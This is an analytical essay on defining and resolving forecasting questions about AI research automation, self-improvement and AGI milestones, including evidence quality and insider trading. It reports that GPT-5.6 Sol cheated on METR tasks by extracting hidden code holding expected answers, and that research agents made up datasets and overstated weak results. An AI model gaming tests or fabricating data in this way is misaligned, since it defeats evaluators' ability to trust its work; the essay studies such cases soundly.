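Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" part of its research uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects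 its course and approves the result. Level 5, "autonomous", involves little or no human work. Epoch AI describes the ratings as "quite subjective".

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of it reached level 5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, a small difference that would matter if someone had to rule on when the rise began.

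A share like this depends heavily on what counts as a piece of work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks and AI leads ten of them. Agents then make it easy to run 50 small analyses that nobody would have bothered with before, and AI leads all 50. The share rises from 10 to 40 per cent, although people do as much of the original work as before. Anthropic's increase may be nothing like this, but a forecasting question would need a fixed list of tasks to rule out this effect.

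OpenAI has a similar milestone, an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, by the company's own measurements, it has built one. It defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern. A forecaster who relied on that word could reasonably object to a YES ruling, because over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also much shorter than "a few days".

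OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for how long their agents run. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. By August, the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, so hours are a poor guide to who is leading.

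Kirgis and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent can lead a research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave these questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for experiments. The researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

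The agents started from sensible ideas, similar to those in the original papers, but tested them on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

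Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the experiment shows how an AI might "lead" a quarter of a laboratory's tasks without being able to lead a project. Most of a laboratory's tasks are narrower than "answer this open question", and whoever assigns them has already made the hard choices. A fair criterion would therefore need outside raters, a random sample from a fixed list of tasks, and a minimum share at level 4, such as half. It should also specify whether choosing the research question counts as one of the tasks.

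### AI that builds its successor

Many people mean full automation when they talk about recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Favaro and Clark use the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028.

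Clark's forecast is about whether an AI *could* build its successor. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI can automate, at the same quality and cost as human researchers, from research that companies have actually automated. A laboratory might have a system capable of building its successor but keep people in charge because of regulation or caution. Clark's forecast would then be right, while a question about whether an AI *has* built its successor would resolve NO.

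"Autonomous" is also hard to define. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes recursive self-improvement as an AI improving itself "with little to no help from humans", which leaves unclear how much help is allowed. People will presumably still buy the chips and pay for the electricity. If they also approve the final training run, arbiters will disagree about whether that is a formality or the most important decision in the project. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but even if the company meets that target, the system would not satisfy a strict definition, because OpenAI says it will work under human supervision.

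A workable criterion would require an AI system to produce a better model from a single instruction and a fixed computing budget, with no person making technical decisions until the new model was finished. The new model would have to beat the old one on tests chosen in advance, by at least as much as a human team had managed with a similar budget. Without that minimum margin, a system could pass by copying itself and giving the copy a little extra training.

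AI progress could speed up long before full automation. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that progress would accelerate substantially before that point. A question that asks only about full automation could therefore correctly resolve NO even as progress accelerates, so that answer may not reassure someone worried about the speed of AI progress.

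### A loop strong enough to sustain acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their model and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration". This happens when AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and training compute, the computing power used to train models. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when something that affects it rises by 1 per cent. If *A* is the efficiency of AI algorithms and *C* is the capability of AI systems, acceleration sustains itself when

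(effect of *A* on the rate of new improvements) + (effect of *C* on that rate) × (effect of *A* on *C*) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it has been well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. The product is the loop that AI adds, in which better algorithms lead to more capable systems, which then find better algorithms. If the sum is above 1, algorithms improve faster and faster, but if it is below 1, the rate of improvement falls over time unless somebody adds more researchers or chips.

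To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors, which must multiply to more than 1. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The remaining factor is the extra research productivity from each additional point on the index, and it has to exceed

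1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Staff whom Anthropic surveyed for a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, although it seems to be strengthening.

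That conclusion depends on some very uncertain inputs. Another cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure, the return to research would be ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, so a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. But if AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the upper end of what technical workers told METR in a survey, the gain is about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold with either efficiency estimate. The answer could therefore depend on staff opinion, which is weak evidence.

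A loop can also pass the threshold and then stall. If AI is good at improving only one component of training, and that component is already at half of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They also think acceleration might be confined to tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and software, and leave the wider economy growing much as before.

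Nobody can hold a laboratory's staff and computing power constant, so any measurement has to estimate how much of the acceleration comes from AI. This makes "AI-attributable" the weak term in the definition. METR studied this question with Anthropic's cooperation from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, which draws on Associated Press reporting, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the gain to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

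The result is hard to square neatly with a threshold of two. Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's best estimate is just below two, but its interval extends well above it. If only 80 per cent of the extra speed counts, 1.9 becomes

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

which is a clearer NO. METR also warned that its measure covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the baseline period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before publication, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

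Even a confirmed doubling would not prove that acceleration sustains itself, since progress could double in speed once and then stay at the new rate. A criterion closer to the definition would require an independent estimate of Cunningham and colleagues' sum, with its entire 95 per cent interval above 1. A 2025 METR study used a measure that is easier to check, the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, that this growth would be three times as fast by 2029. However, a sudden expansion of chip production could produce the same result without any help from AI.

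### Two published questions

Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* looks precise. It requires "a single AI system" to identify and make changes to its "training, architecture, or inference pipeline", and to gain at least 5 per cent on a standardised benchmark in each cycle. The system must complete three cycles in a row with no human intervention between them, and someone independent must verify the result.

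The inference pipeline is everything that happens when a finished model is used, arguably including prompts and scaffolds. The question therefore covers both a program that edits its own instructions and an AI that trains its successor. The word "single" might exclude the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is an archive of many agents, or a laboratory where thousands of agents work together. The rules disqualify "improvement menus" designed by people and require the system to identify the type of change itself. A list of twenty adjustable settings is a menu and a codebase the system can edit freely probably isn't, but most real systems will fall in between.

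The 5 per cent gain could be relative or in percentage points. Suppose a system answers 20 of 200 benchmark questions correctly. On the relative reading, it passes if its next three versions score 21, 23 and 25, but those five extra correct answers could easily be luck. A system that starts at 90 per cent can't pass on either reading, because three gains would take it above 100. Three relative gains compound to about 16 per cent. The definition sets no time limit on a cycle, so a system that improved once a year would meet it without any acceleration.

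The ban on human intervention applies "between" cycles, so an arbiter who reads it literally could allow a person to help during one. Laboratories also monitor their agents. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, and that about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. If a reviewer pauses a run and then lets it continue, the arbiter must decide whether that was an intervention. The text requires independent verification but doesn't name a verifier or specify how much evidence must be public. Manifold will resolve the question. Its traders put the chance at 50 per cent both by December 2029 and by December 2030. Taken literally, that leaves no chance of it happening in 2030, so probably few of them were paying close attention.

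*Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (NMorrison, 2023), a Metaculus question from May 2023, gave forecasters less than two months. An "agentized" language model runs inside a program that lets it plan and act in steps. If "itself" includes that program, a hobbyist's agent that rewrote its own prompt and did slightly better would count. If it means only the model, the agent would have to train new weights, the numerical values the model learns in training. "Improve" does not specify how large the gain must be or which test should measure it, and an agent that rewrites itself fifty times will probably produce a version that scores better by chance.

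The 226 forecasters gave the event a 1 per cent chance, which suggests that they read the question strictly. Metaculus resolved it NO on 5 July. The short deadline made the question easier to resolve, because AI agents in mid-2023 were poor at long tasks. A question with the same title and a 2026 deadline would be much harder to resolve, because some agents now edit their own scaffolds and score better afterwards.

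### Five rulings on the same evidence

The table applies each definition to the main evidence from 2026. A dash means that the evidence has little bearing on the definition.

| Evidence | Edits its own scaffold | Writes most of the code | Leads research | Builds its successor | Sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index: Claude leads 26% of the work | – | Consistent | Met for a quarter of the work | Against: no autonomous work | – |
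| OpenAI's research intern | – | Consistent | Met for well-defined tasks, with frequent help | Against: people set priorities | – |
| Opus 5.5 system card: no sustained twofold acceleration | – | – | – | – | Against |
| METR's study: 1.9 times as fast | – | – | AI mainly assists | Against | Faster, but not shown to be self-sustaining |
| Kirgis and colleagues: both papers rejected | – | Supports: agents did all the engineering | Against, for open-ended questions | Against | – |
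| Cunningham and colleagues: 9% per point against a threshold of 15% | – | – | – | – | Against, with wide uncertainty |
| Ruling for late 2026 | YES | YES at Anthropic | Depends on the threshold | NO | Probably NO |

Most of the evidence for the two YES rulings comes from outside the table. For scaffolds it comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE2, and for code it comes from Anthropic's own count. "Leads research" is the hardest for an arbiter to rule on. Anthropic's index would just meet a threshold of a quarter of all tasks but would not meet a threshold of half. If the system had to answer an open research question well enough to publish, the ruling would be NO. If the question were only whether "recursive self-improvement" had begun, the arbiter could choose any of the answers in the last row.

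### "Starting to happen" and "has not occurred"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That appears to conflict with a paper published the same month, in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Clark, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and others, wrote that an intelligence explosion had not occurred.

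The statements differ mostly in their definitions. Amodei's is true if he means that AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, which Anthropic's index and OpenAI's figures both support. An "intelligence explosion" is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which no arbiter could observe, and even in looser usage it means a runaway process. Both statements can therefore be true at the same time. Clark co-wrote Anthropic's essay on AI building itself, and Pachocki's company had just announced its research intern, so neither can have meant that AI contributes little to its own development.

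There is also little sign so far of disagreement about the facts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a description of a laboratory that runs without people, and both report that AI does much more of the work than it did a year ago. A person can reject the claim of an explosion and still see reason to worry. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

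It is not publicly known whether each new model adds more to research productivity than the one before, or how much more. If the gain per point on Epoch AI's index has risen from 9 to 12 per cent since the spring, Amodei's "starting" is a fair description of a loop approaching its threshold, but if the gain has stayed the same, the word could remain accurate for many years. Both companies have records that would help answer this, but neither has published the figure.

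## Which evidence counts, and how far each kind can be trusted

An arbiter who has a definition still needs evidence that an AI system has met it. This might be a public test, a benchmark score, a scientific paper, a company's statement, a leak, or agreement among journalists or experts. What counts as evidence differs widely between published rules, from OpenAI's word alone in Kalshi's AGI contract to several kinds of evidence in Metaculus' question about the first general AI system.

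### Public demonstrations

A demonstration can prove that a system did a specific task once. It is weaker evidence that the system would do the task again under harder conditions, and whoever stages the demonstration chooses the conditions.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games played by psychology students and paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which was human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of its games, but picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 per cent, so they were not simply guessing.

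GPT-4.5 needed a persona to do well in the Turing test. Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games. A question about whether it can pass a Turing test could therefore resolve either way unless the criteria specify who may write the prompt.

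The study is also a long way from the two-hour adversarial test in Metaculus' question about the first general AI system. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. At that pace, two hours would allow about 230 messages. Suppose that each message has a 1 per cent chance of giving the machine away. The chance that it survives is

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92 in the short game

0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.10 in the long one

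The chance would vary from message to message, but a machine that does well for five minutes may still fail badly over two hours. A skilled interrogator would also use the time better. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, but the most accurate ones said something strange or tried known tricks for making a language model ignore its instructions. The 73 per cent is good evidence for a YES on a question about brief chats with ordinary people, but poor evidence for one on the two-hour question.

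Demonstrations are quick to arrange, and an arbiter can check them if a full record exists. Jones and Bergen published every transcript. A company's edited video is much less useful, because viewers do not see the failed attempts. In Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of rulings by Polymarket's oracle, a similar principle applies to markets on what somebody will say in an interview. The arbiter must use the recording, not a journalist's summary.

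### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so an evaluator can use it to compare many models. Scores often appear on the day a model comes out. They depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and controls what information it can retain, so they are less exact than they look.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI system in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

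| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a question asked whether any AI would score 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, the arbiter could rule NO from the first column of scores and YES from the second. OpenAI's launch announcement gave the score as 99.9 per cent. The company had already argued for its own settings in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. That argument is reasonable if the question is what the product can do. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, and believes a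 future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, but declined to call Astra AGI based on either, because the games have fixed rules and goals that the real world lacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol had caused a different problem for METR (2026), which tried to measure its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what one does with such attempts:

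| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

With a 24-hour threshold, METR's standard method gives NO and the other two give YES. Counting a stolen answer as a success seems wrong, but discarding the attempts leaves no data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An arbiter whose criteria mention only "METR's time horizon" would still have to pick one of the three figures.

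### The leaderboard behind "top AI model"

A rule can also leave out the source. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, gave an AI agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. They excluded a market on whether a version of Claude Opus 4.6 would be "the top-ranked AI model" on the morning of 30 April 2026, because the rule shown to traders did not specify a ranking. Leaderboards can have different leaders on the same day, so a forecaster would have had to guess which leaderboard Kalshi meant.

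The fuller terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* do name a source, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. A trader could easily have missed this rule. Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi's research arm, complained to the exchange about contracts of this kind. Later monthly versions also name the leaderboard in the short rule.

Contracts that name the same leaderboard can still resolve differently when models tie for first, because their tie rules differ. Kalshi's terms break a tie by score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release, so exactly one model wins. Under the contract in Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, every option resolves NO if there is a tie. Under the rule reproduced in Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie for first is enough for YES.

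Sometimes it is clear which source decides a question, but the source's wording leaves the answer open to dispute. Traders bet more than $6 million on Polymarket that "AI" would be *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. *Time* chose the "Architects of AI", and 404 Media reported that both Polymarket and Kalshi ruled against those who had bet on "AI" because the architects are human.

### Papers and developers' statements

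Papers appear later than launch-day scores, but a good one contains enough detail for an outsider to find its weak points. Jones and Bergen report the 36 per cent result next to the 73 per cent one. They also report that Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same persona, won 65 per cent of its games against online participants but only 45 per cent against students. An arbiter who read only the abstract would see a combined figure of 56 per cent and might think it more stable than it is. Their paper was a preprint, released before peer review. A rule that accepts papers should specify whether preprints count and what happens if a later version changes the result.

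A developer's statement can come much sooner, and it may be the only source for what happened inside the company. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously uncharacterised system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a repeating DNA pattern that resembles part of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. About 950 agents had searched genetic data for 21 hours. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the company's claim that the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

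Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had studied the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with the model. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

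Suppose a question had asked whether an AI would independently make a new scientific discovery by the end of that month. Anthropic and Mestre could both be telling the truth about "new", because he had not published. Whether the finding was a "discovery" is also debatable. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody had established what the system does and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

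"Independently" is the hardest part to check. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work, and Anthropic's denial may well be accurate, but outsiders would need its training records to confirm that, along with the exact prompts, which The Irish Times says Anthropic's report did not include. Mestre's dated drafts could show that his work came first, but not that Claude learned anything from it. Both sides have something to gain, since Mestre wants credit for his work and Anthropic is expected to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. An arbiter should not rule YES on this evidence, even though Anthropic's statement was specific, official and prompt.

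### Insider reports and leaks

Leaks are likely to be the earliest public evidence that an AI system has passed a milestone, because employees of the laboratory may know months before anyone else. If a model completes a research project alone in March and the company releases the model in September, a leaked message could be the only public sign of the achievement until then.

Evidence from leaks and insiders is the hardest kind to check. Journalists protect their sources, companies decline to comment, and a leaked document may be only part of a longer one. Even an honest employee may have seen only one team's results, or heard about an impressive run from a colleague who left out the failures. The source may also have bet on the outcome.

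Some laboratory employees have had such bets. In early 2026, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company had dismissed someone who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the message from a report by *WIRED*. OpenAI's policies forbid such trading. The company did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so it is unclear how much money was involved or whether the bets were about AI capabilities.

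This may not have been an isolated case. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) gives two examples. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, and another new account made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after his removal in November 2023. Polymarket's public ledger lets anyone see these trades, but it doesn't name the account owners. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove insider trading, because someone who had read a rumour online might have placed the same bets.

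In the largest documented case of insider betting at a technology company, US authorities charged a Google security engineer in 2026 with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that the bets were on what people were searching for on Google, which has little to do with AI. The charges are unproven, but they show how much a single employee might make from data that no outsider has. AI markets are also big enough to tempt insiders. The Information reported that bets on one OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million, and that companies were scrambling to stop their staff from betting on confidential information.

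Exchanges have rules against this. The Kalshi contract in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* bars trading by employees of the source agency and by anyone who holds material non-public information about what decides the contract. The source agency is the leaderboard's operator, so the ban on employees does not cover people who work at OpenAI or Google. Only the second ban might, and enforcing it means finding out what each trader knew. In *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026), Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though the Polymarket accounts above did come to light through public trading records. But an investigation that identifies a trader a year later does not help an arbiter who has to judge an anonymous report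 now.

Insider trading can make a forecast more accurate. If an employee who knows the launch date buys YES shares, the price moves towards the truth, at the expense of whoever sold them the shares. The danger to a ruling comes from an insider who trades first and talks to a journalist afterwards. Suppose an employee buys 50,000 YES shares in an AGI market at 12 cents each, for $6,000. A story based on their anonymous account pushes the price to 30 cents, and they sell for $15,000. They keep the $9,000 profit even if the market later resolves NO. A rule against counting leaks as evidence would protect the ruling, but insiders would still have an incentive to plant them.

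The documented cases involve people who allegedly traded on true information, not people who invented stories. Still, the mere possibility should make an arbiter more cautious. Suppose the arbiter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory has secretly reached a milestone. If it has, there is an even chance that somebody leaks the news, and if it has not, there is a 5 per cent chance of a false report. After a leak, the probability that the milestone is real becomes

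(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

If bets raise the chance of a false report from 5 to 20 per cent, the same leak gives only

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.22

These inputs are invented, but neither result would justify a YES. A leak is more useful as a reason to investigate. If it names a model, a test and a date, the arbiter can ask the company about them. If the company later publishes its records, the leak may help establish when the event happened. Polymarket's precedents exclude leaks and rumours in markets on company results, and estimates or leaks in markets on economic statistics unless the rules explicitly allow press consensus.

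### Press and expert consensus

Journalists can do checks that an arbiter has no time for. In the enzyme dispute they found Mestre, put his account to Anthropic and asked outside biologists what the result was worth. But many reports of an AI launch come from the same press release, so they are not independent sources.

After Astra's launch, a comparison of its 99.9 per cent score on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the comparison without this caveat. An arbiter who counted headlines in the first few days would have found a strong consensus based on scores from two different test setups.

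Polymarket often accepts "a consensus of credible reporting" in place of an official source. Under its precedents, a ruling based on such a consensus is valid even if the official source later contradicts it, provided that the consensus was clear at the time and the rules allowed it. The oracle's voters have not applied this consistently. In 2025, they insisted on official confirmation of the winner of an IndyCar race, although the rules allowed press consensus. They accepted press consensus for the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, where later counting could also have changed the result.

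Experts can weigh all the other evidence, including whether a benchmark measured anything important. Polymarket's market on a US recession in 2025 relied on one expert body, the National Bureau of Economic Research, and excluded other definitions of a recession. This works because economists and traders already treat the bureau as the authority, but AI has no equivalent body. A vote among AI experts would take time to organise, and the result would partly reflect which definition of AGI each expert prefers.

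### A ranking and its cost

The order below is a reasonable one for a question about what an AI system can do, assuming each kind of evidence is a good example of its type.

| Rank | Evidence | Who controls it | When it arrives | Rules that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark score from an independent tester, with settings fixed in advance | Tester | Days to months after access | Kalshi's model rankings; Metaculus' AGI tests |
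| 2 | Public demonstration with a complete record | Whoever stages it | Immediately | Metaculus' AGI questions |
| 3 | Paper with public data | Authors, then reviewers | Weeks to years | Marcus and Brundage's bet, at the judges' discretion |
| 4 | Expert consensus | The experts and whoever selects them | Months or more | Metaculus' committee option; Polymarket's recession market |
| 5 | Developer's statement | Developer | Whenever it suits the developer | Announcement contracts; Metaculus' general AI question |
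| 6 | Press consensus | Editors, and often the developer's press office | Hours to days | Polymarket, often as a second source |
| 7 | Insider report | Source and journalist | Possibly before everything else | None of the contracts above |

The ranking of evidence depends on the question. If a contract is about whether a developer will announce something, the developer's statement is the event itself, so no other evidence can outrank it. If the question is what share of a laboratory's research AI leads, the developer has the only complete records, and an outside benchmark is at best indirect evidence.

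The main objection to a strict ranking is that it delays rulings on secret systems. While a company keeps a model private, outsiders can't test it, watch it work or study it in a paper unless the company lets them. An arbiter who accepts only the top three kinds of evidence must either wait or rule NO at the deadline. That NO could be false, and it might never be corrected if the company never releases the model. The delay would be longest for systems that a company uses privately to speed up its own research, and those are the systems that people worried about self-improving AI most want to know about.

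Evaluators with confidential access can shorten the wait, but the developer usually sets the terms. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If such an evaluator publishes nothing about a secret model, an arbiter cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing or lacked permission to publish.

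The objection is strongest when someone needs the answer urgently, for example to decide whether a laboratory should pause. For scoring forecasts, a late ruling usually does less harm than a wrong one, because a false YES pays the wrong people and may be hard to reverse. The criteria can let the arbiter keep a question open past its deadline to wait for evidence about what happened before it. But this helps only if the developer eventually releases the model or its records.

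## How a date is assigned after the fact

An arbiter who waits for a developer's records may learn in 2029 that an AI system reached a milestone in 2027. The ruling then needs an event date, and one system can supply at least six candidates:

- The laboratory builds it. Only internal records show this day, and the staff may not have noticed it if nobody had yet run the right test.
- Outsiders see it work, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.
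- The developer publishes a paper or report with enough detail for others to check.
- The developer announces that the system has reached the milestone. This can come before publication, or long after it.
- Most informed people accept the claim. No document records this day, so someone would have to estimate it from surveys or press coverage.
- The arbiter issues the ruling.

### One system, three possible winners

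Suppose three people enter a contest to guess when an AI will first reach a milestone, and the closest date wins. Clara guesses 1 April 2027, David 1 July and Elif 1 November. A laboratory builds a qualifying system on 10 March 2027, shows it to outsiders on 2 June and publishes the details on 20 September. The arbiter rules on 15 January 2028. The table gives each entrant's error in days.

| Date the contest uses | Clara | David | Elif | Winner |
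|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built, 10 March 2027 | 22 | 113 | 236 | Clara |
| Shown, 2 June 2027 | 62 | 29 | 152 | David |
| Published, 20 September 2027 | 172 | 81 | 42 | Elif |
| Ruled on, 15 January 2028 | 289 | 198 | 75 | Elif |

If the rules specify only "when AI reaches the milestone", and not which kind of date counts, all three entrants could agree on every fact about the system and still each claim the prize. An arbiter who chooses the kind of date after reading the entries also chooses the winner, and hindsight can sway even an honest arbiter.

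Entrants also need to know which date will count before they guess. The ruling comes 311 days after the laboratory builds the system, so a forecast that gets the build date exactly right would miss the ruling date by about ten months. The choice of date can also change the answer to a yes-or-no question with a deadline. "Will AI reach the milestone by the end of 2027?" resolves YES if any of the first three dates counts and NO if the ruling date does.

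### Metaculus' rule for its AGI questions

Metaculus decided in advance which date would count. Under the original text of its older AGI question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the answer is the first date on which a system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria" is "publicly described", along with its capabilities. A talk, press release or paper is enough. Manifold's copy of the harder question has the same sentence. Under this rule, David wins the contest if the laboratory showed its system at a public talk on 2 June. If it showed the system only to a few people who had promised to keep quiet, the date becomes 20 September and Elif wins.

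The rule does not say how specifically a system's capabilities must have been described. Suppose somebody runs all four tests of the older question on GPT-6 Astra in March 2027, and it passes. OpenAI described the model publicly on 3 September 2026 but did not mention *Montezuma's Revenge*. One arbiter might backdate the milestone to the launch, because the public knew of the system and broadly what it could do. Another might choose March 2027, six months later, because nobody had described the required capabilities before then. The March date seems closer to the text, which asks for a description of the capabilities as well as the system.

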